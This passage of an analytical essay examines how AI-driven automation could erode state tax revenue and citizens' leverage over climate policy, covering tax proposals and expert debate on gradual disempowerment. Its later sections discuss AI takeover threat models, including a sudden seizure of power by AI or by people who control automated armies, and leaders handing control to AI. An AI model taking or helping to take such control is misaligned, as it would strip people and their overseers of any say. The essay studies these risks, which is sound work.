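The loss is 4.5 points, roughly a tenth of these governments' tax revenue. An economy 11% larger would make up for it. Even if workers' share of income fell by half, a state could therefore manage comfortably as long as it could still tax capital.

That condition matters more than the labour share. If owners avoided half of the capital tax by moving their profits abroad, the loss would be 11.7 points, more than a quarter of all tax revenue. The estimate also assumes that revenue from consumption taxes doesn't fall, although owners might save much more of their income than workers do.

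Even in the favourable case, the state would depend less on workers, whose share of the revenue in the table would fall from two-thirds to two-fifths. This would move the country towards step 3, but the state would still have reason to serve workers. In the terms of rentier state theory, such a country would be far closer to Norway than to an oil monarchy.

Bastani and colleagues model a smaller change in more detail, in which machines take over a further 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If health care and education grow as fast as people want them to, the government's deficit widens by 0.87% of value added. If the government freezes those services, its budget improves by 1.54%. So growth from AI could pay for climate protection, but only if voters accepted less of something else.

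The result is worse when foreigners own the machines. The budget can then deteriorate even if public services are frozen, because profits paid abroad escape the consumption tax and often the capital tax too. Most European countries would be in this position if they bought their AI from American or Chinese companies.

Raising taxes on the remaining workers would not help for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour could ever raise, as a share of output:

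maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε (epsilon) measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 5% when it is 5%.

### What voters can stop

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. Political Wire reported this count, which came from CNBC, in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

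These votes are evidence against step 4, because the voters' power did not depend on being useful to the companies. A finished data centre employs few people, so a strike by local residents would have had little effect on its owner. The voters won because local law gave them a say over what companies build.

The results are less encouraging for the climate. Higher bills and dirty air are local harms that appear quickly, like the river pollution in the first section. A company that loses a vote in one county can build in the next, where its power plant will warm the planet just as much. Local voters are in a similar position to the three voters in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, who could restrain themselves but not the other two players.

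American voters have achieved much less through their influence over national climate policy. In 2025, Congress cut short the tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars that it had passed three years earlier. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement, the main international climate accord, for the second time, and President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the underlying United Nations climate treaty. In February, the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but new climate laws would still need Trump's signature.

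An elected government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on workers made all these decisions. So a state can neglect the climate without becoming a rentier state, and voters can choose a government that does so, whether or not climate is the reason for their choice.

Other countries' commitments remain in place on paper, but they are too weak to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that fully meeting national pledges would lower this to 2.3–2.5°C.

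Money for poorer countries is also shrinking. Cross-border public climate finance fell by 6% in 2024, Abraham and colleagues report, although rich countries had just led an agreement to raise $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Overall development aid, which pays for much of this work, fell by 23.3% in 2025. The United States accounted for 70% of that drop, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). The people affected by these cuts have no vote in the countries that make them, so step 4 already describes climate politics fairly accurately for someone in Chad or Bangladesh.

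### Was climate action failing before AI?

Governments signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. By 2025, yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT's release in 2022, in economies that needed human workers.

People often say they would pay to fight global warming. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) reports a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69% said they were willing to give 1% of their household income every month, and 89% wanted their government to do more. But voters in Washington, one of the greener US states, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. In France, a rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests of 2018. Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in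 2025 after it became unpopular.

In these cases people used their leverage to avoid paying. A public that lost this leverage could no longer block such measures, as with fuel subsidies in oil states. In the scenario, most citizens want the work done. This matches what people tell pollsters, but it is less true of how they vote on particular taxes.

Democratic politics has been slow, but it has moved in the right direction often enough to matter. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, and the European Union has cut its own by more than a third. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. Voters in Washington State also changed course, voting by a wide margin in 2024 to keep a law that makes large polluters pay.

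Whether AI is to blame for an unpaid climate bill therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If the world was going to leave three-quarters of the bill unpaid anyway, AI would be responsible only for what it added, such as extra electricity demand, or for progress it prevented. The prevented progress could be the larger effect. Washington's voters could reverse themselves because they still had the power to decide, which voters would lose in the scenario.

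### Taxing what people buy, and later what machines own

Several economists have proposed ways for a state to keep raising revenue after wages shrink. Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. For this stage, they recommend moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption, such as the value added tax (VAT) that shops in most countries include in their prices.

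Everyone who buys things pays a consumption tax, including owners. To replace all its taxes with this one, the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% of the pre-tax price, or about $27 of every $100 a shopper spends. Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax to a tax on profits because it does not discourage investment. An owner pays the same rate whether they spend their money now or later.

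The main legal way to avoid the consumption tax is not to spend. A household that spends its entire $20,000 yearly allowance would pay about $5,450, or 27% of its income. An owner with an income of $100 billion who spends $1 billion would pay $273 million, or 0.27% of their income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also notes that consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor. Korinek and Lockwood would correct for this by sharing the revenue equally, so that poorer people would get back more than they paid.

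Every OECD country except the United States has a value-added tax (VAT), which provides about a fifth of tax revenue in the average OECD country. But these precedents come from countries where people earn and spend wages.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems or a few owners who already have everything they want put most of the output back into more machines. A consumption tax cannot reach that money, so the state has to tax the machines themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a question of how much to harvest from a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital is

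tax rate = 1 − β

where β (beta) is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4%.

Suppose the machines are worth $100 billion and grow by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax takes $4.8 billion in the first year and leaves machines worth $115.2 billion. A 10% tax takes $12 billion but leaves only $108 billion to grow. After about fifteen years the lower tax brings in more money each year because there are many more machines to tax, though impatient people would still prefer the higher rate.

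The owner of the machines pays the tax, and could avoid it by moving the machines or their profits to another country. The nearest precedent, corporate tax, is discouraging. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large companies. In January 2026, under pressure from the United States, they agreed to exempt American multinationals, including the largest AI companies, from the main rules.

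Economists also disagree about when to start taxing AI. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing AI used in production during the first stage, because the tax would slow growth. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

A state could instead own part of the AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for companies to pay a tax in shares. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. Moving profits to a tax haven would not help them much, since the state would own part of those profits too. But a company could still move its headquarters before the law passed. The American government did something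 similar in 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies. The funds of Norway and Alaska show that a state can save such wealth for its people.

Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government setting taxes wants to make its people as well off as possible, which contradicts step 3. Their work shows that such a government could stay solvent without workers, but not that it would keep putting its people's welfare first.

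It also does not show that the state would spend the money on the climate. A carbon tax, though, cuts emissions whatever the government does with the revenue. Even a selfish government might like one, because a tax of $50 a tonne on 40 billion tonnes of emissions would raise $2 trillion a year, as much as the world now puts into climate protection. The obstacle would be owners threatening to leave if the tax were imposed.

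### Taxing tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already charge by the token. Under a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents and probably pass much of this on to the customer.

The country where the customer lives would collect the tax. This would help with the problem that Bastani and colleagues found, because a country could tax AI that foreigners own and run elsewhere.

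A company could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it used, which is hard to detect because the same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways. It could also hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Irwin, Wu and Barez want the cloud companies that run the models to keep independent records. Where records were unreliable, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the one they report. Neither method works reliably yet, so for now inspectors would need access to the models. A business that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid all these checks.

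The closest precedent is the digital services tax that several countries have placed on large internet companies. The United States threatened tariffs in response, and Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, which is the same logic as Nordhaus's climate club.

A more basic weakness is that the tax would exempt AI that businesses use to make other things. The exemption avoids slowing investment, but in an AI-dominated economy nearly all AI would be used that way. If consumers bought 5% of all tokens, a 10% tax would collect only 0.5% of total spending on tokens. The tax would also do little for the climate, since the rate would be the same whether a model ran on coal or solar power.

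### Directing AI wealth to the climate

Francesco Fuso Nerini, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, addresses the scenario's question more directly than the tax economists do. In *AI economics for the common good*, which Oxford's Environmental Change Institute has summarised, he argues that wealth from AI should help pay for climate and development goals. He discusses taxes on windfall profits, public wealth funds and voluntary contributions from AI companies.

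The most profitable companies pay a windfall tax, though they can try to avoid it by shifting profits abroad or arguing that their profits are a normal reward for risk. In 2022, when energy prices soared, the European Union required its members to take at least 33% of fossil fuel companies' unusually high profits. That tax was temporary and came during a crisis that voters could see in their heating bills. AI profits might grow for years without a comparable crisis.

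Voluntary contributions are even easier to avoid, as the weakening company pledges show. Money that companies do set aside may go to causes other than climate change. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation received a stake of about 26% in the business and announced a first commitment of $25 billion to health and protection against the risks of AI.

Fuso Nerini's most original proposal is to pay people for useful work that markets do not reward, such as restoring a wetland or distributing food. AI tools and other participants would check the work, and the money would come from AI profits, charities or matching funds. Costa Rica has similarly paid landowners to protect forests since 1997, largely from a fuel tax. Cheating is the obvious danger, since a participant could claim credit for protecting a forest that nobody was going to cut down.

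This would give people an income and something worthwhile to do, but no new power over whoever paid them, because a strike by wetland workers would damage the wetlands without hurting the AI companies.

### Living on the state's goodwill

That weakness is a form of the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* that redistribution makes people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Taxing consumption does not solve this. Suppose the state pays a citizen $20,000 and gets $5,450 of it back in tax when the citizen spends it. The state is still $14,550 worse off than if the citizen did not exist, whereas a worker who pays $5,450 in tax adds that amount to the budget.

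One reply is to give people property instead of an allowance. Korinek and Lockwood discuss "universal basic capital", under which everyone would own shares in AI companies. Shareholders receive dividends without asking an official, and can vote at company meetings. But shares depend on courts to protect them, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could tax or seize them. Ownership makes this more visible, but that helps only while people can still punish the government for it.

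Another answer is to act early. Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass these taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, and Korinek and Lockwood would set up public funds before labour loses its importance. Workers could use the leverage they have now to secure rights that would be hard to withdraw later. The same approach could help the climate, for example through a constitutional rule that reserved part of all AI revenue for it. Judges and officials would still have to be willing to enforce such a rule.

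Pensioners are the best evidence that people can live on state money and still have political power. Most no longer work and many depend on a public pension, yet politicians in nearly every democracy are afraid to cut pensions because older people vote in large numbers. This suggests that the vote can protect people who no longer earn, contrary to step 3. But today's pensioners paid contributions for decades, which makes the pension feel owed to them, and their working children expect the same treatment. Pensioners have also succeeded in defending their own incomes, whereas voters on an allowance would have to defend a climate programme that mostly benefits strangers and people not yet born.

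## Expert argument: would unpaid bills become a lasting loss of control?

Step 5 is the claim that the climate threat goes unanswered and the loss of human control becomes permanent. No society has yet handed most of its work to machines, so the evidence consists of argument and expert judgement. The experts make a reasonable case that people could lose much of their ability to respond to slow dangers, but their case that the loss would be permanent is weaker. They also disagree about whether the loss would affect the people who own and command the machines.

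Control over collective destiny here means the ability to notice a threat, agree on a response and carry it out. A society that understands climate change and chooses to live with it still has control. It has lost control if most of its members want to stop the warming but no longer can.

### How a society loses the ability to respond

These three abilities come from an essay by Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, which calls them reasoning, coordination and implementation capacity. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it. When organised crime takes over a city, for example, it frightens witnesses and bribes police officers, which makes the next crime easier.

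Suppose that in 2060, in an AI-dominated economy, part of the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse, which would raise sea level by about three metres over several centuries. To notice the danger, somebody has to measure the ice and interpret the measurements. But the state has trained few ice scientists because it gains nothing from educated citizens, so ministers rely on AI forecasts that nobody in the government can check.

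Governments and owners then have to agree on who pays. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects politics to become fiercer once people live on state allowances. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he predicted that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger allowance would be their only way to get richer. Even citizens who agreed on saving the ice would still compete with one another for the money needed to do it.

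Even with an agreement, somebody has to build the clean power plants and carbon removal machines. A government can hire builders today, but in 2060 it would need the owners' robots, and an owner who disliked the plan could refuse to supply them.

In this example, AI does most of the damage to people's ability to respond and the melting ice does very little, so climate change is not quite a disempowerment spiral. Another comparison in *Disempowerment spirals* fits better. HIV destroys the immune system, and the patient then dies of an infection that a healthy body would have fought off. AI would correspond to HIV, and warming to one of several possible infections.

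Climate damage can set off a spiral of its own in a small, poor country. In 2017 Hurricane Maria did damage worth more than twice Dominica's yearly output, which left the island with less money to prepare for the next storm. An economy growing at 20% a year would rarely face losses that large relative to its output.

Most spirals have a critical threshold, after which the victim cannot recover without outside help. According to *Disempowerment spirals*, this point usually comes well before the victim is powerless, and people can rarely tell when they pass it. The essay admits that it has no "tight argument" that most existential risks follow this pattern. It suggests that the best objection is probably that humanity never had enough control.

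That objection has some force for climate change, because emissions have risen by about two-thirds since governments first agreed to address them. But people have dealt with one global threat to the atmosphere. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and industry has since stopped making nearly all of them. That problem was much cheaper to solve, so the example shows only that humanity has had all three capacities, not that they were ever strong enough to deal with climate change.

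People can also rebuild capacity after losing it. In spring 2025, the US government dismissed the scientists writing its next national climate assessment and stopped updating a database of billion-dollar disasters. Within months, the non-profit Climate Central had hired the scientist who had run the database and revived it. This was possible because the expert was still available and donors could pay. Both conditions could fail in an economy where few people train for such work and few have money to give.

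### Policy myopia as a route to permanence

Sahoo (2026) gives a more ambitious account of how the loss becomes permanent in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that AI would worsen policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. Systems that choose what people see would favour whatever is most dramatic, and governments would spend money on that. Offices that work on prevention would lose staff to emergencies until nobody in them could plan decades ahead. Meanwhile, the AI systems that allocate public money would keep following the values their designers gave them, and people who wanted to change those values would no longer have institutions able to do so.

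Under such a system, a flooded town would get relief money while the emissions that worsened the flood continued. Sahoo supports the argument with a simple model:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δD − α)

Capacity means people's ability to question and change what AI decides, and D is the share of decisions that AI makes. The model sets δ (delta), the yearly loss from delegating decisions, at 8%. It sets α (alpha), the yearly loss from lack of practice, at 9%, but this loss applies only in years when people do not use their capacity. If AI makes every decision, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 40 to 50 with the slowest rates of loss, and considers the result robust because every version ends the same way.

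The model has no term for rebuilding capacity, so it could hardly have ended differently. If training and hiring added 5% a year, capacity would grow as long as people kept using it and AI made fewer than about 60% of decisions. Real institutions do recover. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, lost about a sixth of its staff between 1980 and 1983, but by 1987 it employed more people than before the cuts.

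Sahoo's evidence for the rates of loss is also poor. One source for the claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20% a month is a psychology article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is about forgetting over seconds and argues that time alone does not cause it. According to a case study of the US budget, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo says these amounts were 86% and 52% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%.

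The basic idea is still plausible, and the response to COVID-19 illustrates it better than the model does. The US Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in relief after the pandemic began. An international fund to prepare for the next pandemic attracted pledges of only about $3 billion in its first few years, although the World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that more than $10 billion a year was needed. This shows that governments neglect prevention, but it doesn't show that they eventually become unable to change.

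### Would anyone stay in control?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research group Forethought, thinks some people would stay in control as long as AI systems did what their owners wanted, as the climate scenario assumes they would. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could lose their wages and much of their political influence, but argues that the profits from AI would still go to the humans who owned it. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left.

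Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the main AI companies and states would compete until they had all lost power. There would be only a few dozen of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone through obedient AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

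Davidson asks for concrete cases where people would have strong incentives to do things that harm humans, and mentions heavy emissions as a possible example. In economic theory, the incentive to emit heavily is strong among several rival owners but weak when one owner holds nearly everything. The extreme concentration of power that Davidson fears could therefore be better for the climate than competition, though much worse for freedom.

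Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people may keep formal power but lose real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. In Kulveit's view, the AI systems that run a government or company would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who could become a figurehead.

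Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they remembered this. The history of the monarchy may therefore be a better precedent for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual one.

A second author suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for handing control to the AI afterward. Others would then feel pressure to accept similar deals to avoid falling behind. This reply applies well to climate change, since a ruler content to lose everything in a hundred years would be unlikely to pay to limit sea-level rise after that.

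Good advice may also matter less than Davidson hopes. Governments have acted on only some of the broadly accurate warnings that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has given them since 1990. An AI adviser could be more persuasive and tailor its warnings to each leader, but leaders would still decide which advisers to listen to.

The philosopher Adam Bales, who is not part of this exchange, reaches a cautious conclusion that favours Davidson. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he finds that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

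If Davidson is right, step 5 is false for humanity as a whole but could still be true for almost everyone alive. Thirty people who controlled the world's machines could stop climate change if they chose to. A farmer in Bangladesh would depend on their goodwill and have no way to replace them.

Rule by a few has rarely been permanent, because rulers die and soldiers change sides. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Duvenaud warns that an automated army would follow whoever had administrator access to it. He thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment followed by a sudden seizure of power, by people or AI. On that view, gradual disempowerment would make a takeover easier, and the takeover would be the main reason the loss of control became permanent.

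### Loyal AI delegates and the free-rider problem

Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among the possible remedies. A delegate would be a personal AI system that understood its user's interests and argued, voted or negotiated on the user's behalf. If everyone had one, a shop assistant could have a negotiator as skilled as a billionaire's.

Duvenaud calls loyal AI the biggest reason for hope but doubts that it would be enough. People can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it, even when everyone gets good advice. He also expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves and give the public restricted versions, because few governments would tolerate an AI that could organise an effective revolt.

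Critics such as Davidson reply that AI would make agreements much easier to reach. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people affected by pollution could always strike a deal that left everyone better off. Climate talks are expensive and slow, and involve nearly 200 governments. With AI, delegates could compare millions of possible deals overnight.

Even when bargaining is cheap, owners still have an incentive to free ride. Among the first section's twenty owners, each cut costs the owner who makes it $50 and saves every owner $10 of damage. If all twenty make a cut, each gains $150. But an owner who stays out while the other nineteen make cuts pays nothing and avoids $190 of damage. A perfectly loyal delegate would therefore advise its owner to stay out.

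The others could try to prevent this with a contract that takes effect only if all twenty sign. An owner who refused would then gain nothing, instead of $150. But if one did refuse, the other nineteen would still gain $140 each by going ahead, so the refuser's delegate would expect them to do so. Any six owners would gain by acting without the rest, so each delegate might hurry to commit its owner to staying out before the others did.

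Unbreakable contracts would solve this problem if all the owners had to sign them before they could commit to anything else. When Tewolde and colleagues gave selfish AI players automatically enforced contracts, the players achieved most of the possible gains from cooperation. Outside a game, each side would need proof that the other's AI would comply. According to Davidson, a country would have to open its AI systems to a rival's inspectors to provide that proof, and might refuse for fear that they would steal its secrets. The co-author who imagined leaders giving up control on purpose adds that there is often no obviously fair way to divide the gains. In climate negotiations, for example, India and the United States disagree about how much past emissions should count.

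Delegates might do more for ordinary people than for owners. If eight billion people gave an average of $280 a year, they would raise roughly 2% of world income, the cost of the programme in the opening story. No charity could negotiate with each of them, but delegates could, and they could agree that nobody would pay until enough others had promised to. This would weaken step 4 if people still had money to spare. A delegate could do little for someone with no money, job or effective vote, because that person would have nothing to offer in a negotiation.

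Duvenaud expects people's influence to shrink while the technology for making agreements improves, and does not know which will happen faster. The outcome may depend on whether good delegates arrive while workers and voters still have influence. If they do, people could use them to secure lasting rights. If they arrive later, the agreements may be between machines or their owners and leave everyone else out.

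### Is the economic system to blame?

O'Neill and colleagues, the economists who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, think this debate blames AI too much. They argue that companies competing for profit will build AI that serves profit, however well engineers control it. They call this the "economic alignment problem". They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames capitalism rather than the technology.

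They argue that climate change proves better technology is not enough. People already know that they have to stop burning fossil fuels, and renewable power is cheap, but vested interests and weak institutions stand in the way. More capable AI would add to what people know without making them more willing to act. This argument fits the record of climate policy before AI, and it is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to solve the problem by itself.

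Their remedies include legal caps on energy and material use, limits on computing, and turning AI companies into non-profits or public institutions. They also favour AI tools that answer questions or solve specific problems over agents that act on their own. A cap on emissions would work regardless of how fast the economy grew or how cheap energy became. But a government would have to pass and enforce it against the owners' wishes, and according to step 5, people would lose the capacities needed to do that.

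It is less clear that a different economic system would avoid the scenario. The Soviet Union had no private owners and emitted more carbon dioxide per unit of output than the United States. O'Neill and colleagues could answer that the Soviet Union also pursued growth. But even if every country gave up growth, each could still free ride on the others' emissions cuts. Britain has also halved its emissions while its market economy grew. The economic system probably makes the problem harder without being its only cause.

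### Is climate change an existential threat?

Grey and Segerie call a catastrophe existential if humanity can never regain its full potential. Most researchers think climate change is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe by itself. The IPCC's latest full assessment, completed in 2023, describes deadly heat, failed harvests and flooded coasts, but does not forecast human extinction.

Some of the physical damage would be permanent on any human timescale. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 6 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming is held to 2°C, and by 19 to 22 metres at 5°C. People who regained control in 2200 could not quickly refreeze the ice, but they could still move cities inland at great cost. Permanent sea-level rise would therefore not by itself make the loss of control permanent.

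The best-known case for taking the worst outcomes more seriously is *Climate Endgame*, which Luke Kemp and colleagues published in 2022. They argued that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more, and that famine, extreme weather, war and disease could combine to bring down societies. If emissions and population stayed high, about two billion people could live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Kemp and colleagues did not estimate the chance of extinction, but they wanted scientists to study it.

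Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already paid plenty of attention to extreme outcomes, because so many studies used implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that studying high emissions was not the same as studying the collapse of societies. Both points are fair, because clean energy has made the highest emissions paths much less likely, and few models include wars or failing governments.

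In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a 1-in-10 chance that AI would. According to New Space Economy (2026), Ord also considered climate change a "threat multiplier" that could make other dangers, such as war, more likely. In 2024 Ord said the risk looked lower because emissions forecasts had fallen and scientists had ruled out some of the highest estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

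The answer also depends on what people count as existential. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field usually defines existential risk by the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future, which most people value less than the researchers do. Under that definition, a disaster that killed a billion people might not count if civilisation later recovered.

If climate change is severe but not existential, neglecting it matters for step 5 mainly because it is a symptom of a more general weakness. *Disempowerment spirals* points out that a threat that weakens a society usually also weakens its response to many other dangers. A world that could not organise itself to limit warming might also fail to stop an engineered pandemic or restrain a dangerous AI system.

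The inference is only partly sound, because owners would have different incentives in each case. A pandemic can kill a billionaire within weeks, so owners would have strong reasons to pay for vaccines and monitoring, and some of that spending would benefit other people. Dangerous AI is more like climate change, since each company gains by pushing ahead while everyone shares the risk. But losing control of AI would threaten the owners' own lives and property, which gives them more reason to cooperate than warming does. Failure on climate would be a warning about humanity's ability to handle other threats, but weak evidence about any particular one.

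### What the probability estimates cover

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he estimated the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80%. By doom he meant the destruction of almost everything he values, which would include a future where people survived as poor digital copies that nobody ever ran. The interviewer had asked for separate estimates for sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total.

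His estimate falls to 5 or 10% if a lively future full of competing AI beings counts as good, even without humans. Most of the original figure therefore depends on his judgements that competition will win out over any world government or treaty and that the result would be bad. Duvenaud said nobody should take his answer on whether competition will win out "very seriously", and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, expected the opposite.

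Critch's figures, from the essay on industrial dehumanization, cover extinction only. He gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first highly capable AI systems and die out as a result, and a 50% chance that they survive this but gradually hand the economy to machines and die out from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war. The two figures do not overlap, because Critch counts any extinction that follows a sudden loss of control in the first. That leaves a 15% chance that humanity survives. On these figures, if people got through the first danger, their chance of dying out from the second would be 50/65, or about 77%.

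| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud | 70–80% by 2100 | Loss of nearly everything he values, sudden or gradual |
| Duvenaud, if a future of competing AI counts as good | 5–10% | Mainly a lasting world power with the wrong values |
| Critch | 35% | Extinction after a sudden loss of control over AI |
| Critch | 50% | Extinction through gradual automation of the economy |
| Ord (2020) | 0.1% within a century | Existential catastrophe caused by climate change |

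None of these estimates is for the climate scenario. Critch places most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040 and expects the last people to die by 2050. On that timeline, humanity would be gone before most of the damage from today's emissions arrived, so the unpaid climate bill would hardly matter.

Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* told researchers that complete disempowerment and extinction, sudden or gradual, "could be more likely than not" (Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*). People who write papers about a danger are usually more worried about it than their colleagues. 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the problem, says it is very uncertain how likely the problem is.

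Surveys cover a wider range of experts. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, about two-thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, while 38% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. One group, asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median answer of 5%. Another group, asked only about cases in which people could not control the AI, gave a median of 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

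Discussion does not seem to settle the matter either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and people with excellent forecasting records debated such risks for months. At the end, the median specialist in AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median skilled forecaster put it at about 0.4%. Both groups underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists expected this in 2030 and the skilled forecasters in 2035, but it happened in 2025. That mistake is a reason to expect step 1 sooner, but it is little evidence of whether people would keep control afterwards.

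Nobody can check a forecast of permanent disempowerment against past cases, so evidence about smaller changes would be more useful. Duvenaud says that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is helping to develop an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud is helping to train language models only on text written before a certain year, such as 1930, to test how well they predict what happened next. If the method works, researchers could ask a current model what a particular policy would probably lead to, such as replacing an army's soldiers with machines. The answers would be least reliable for an economy run by AI, because historical texts contain no examples of one.
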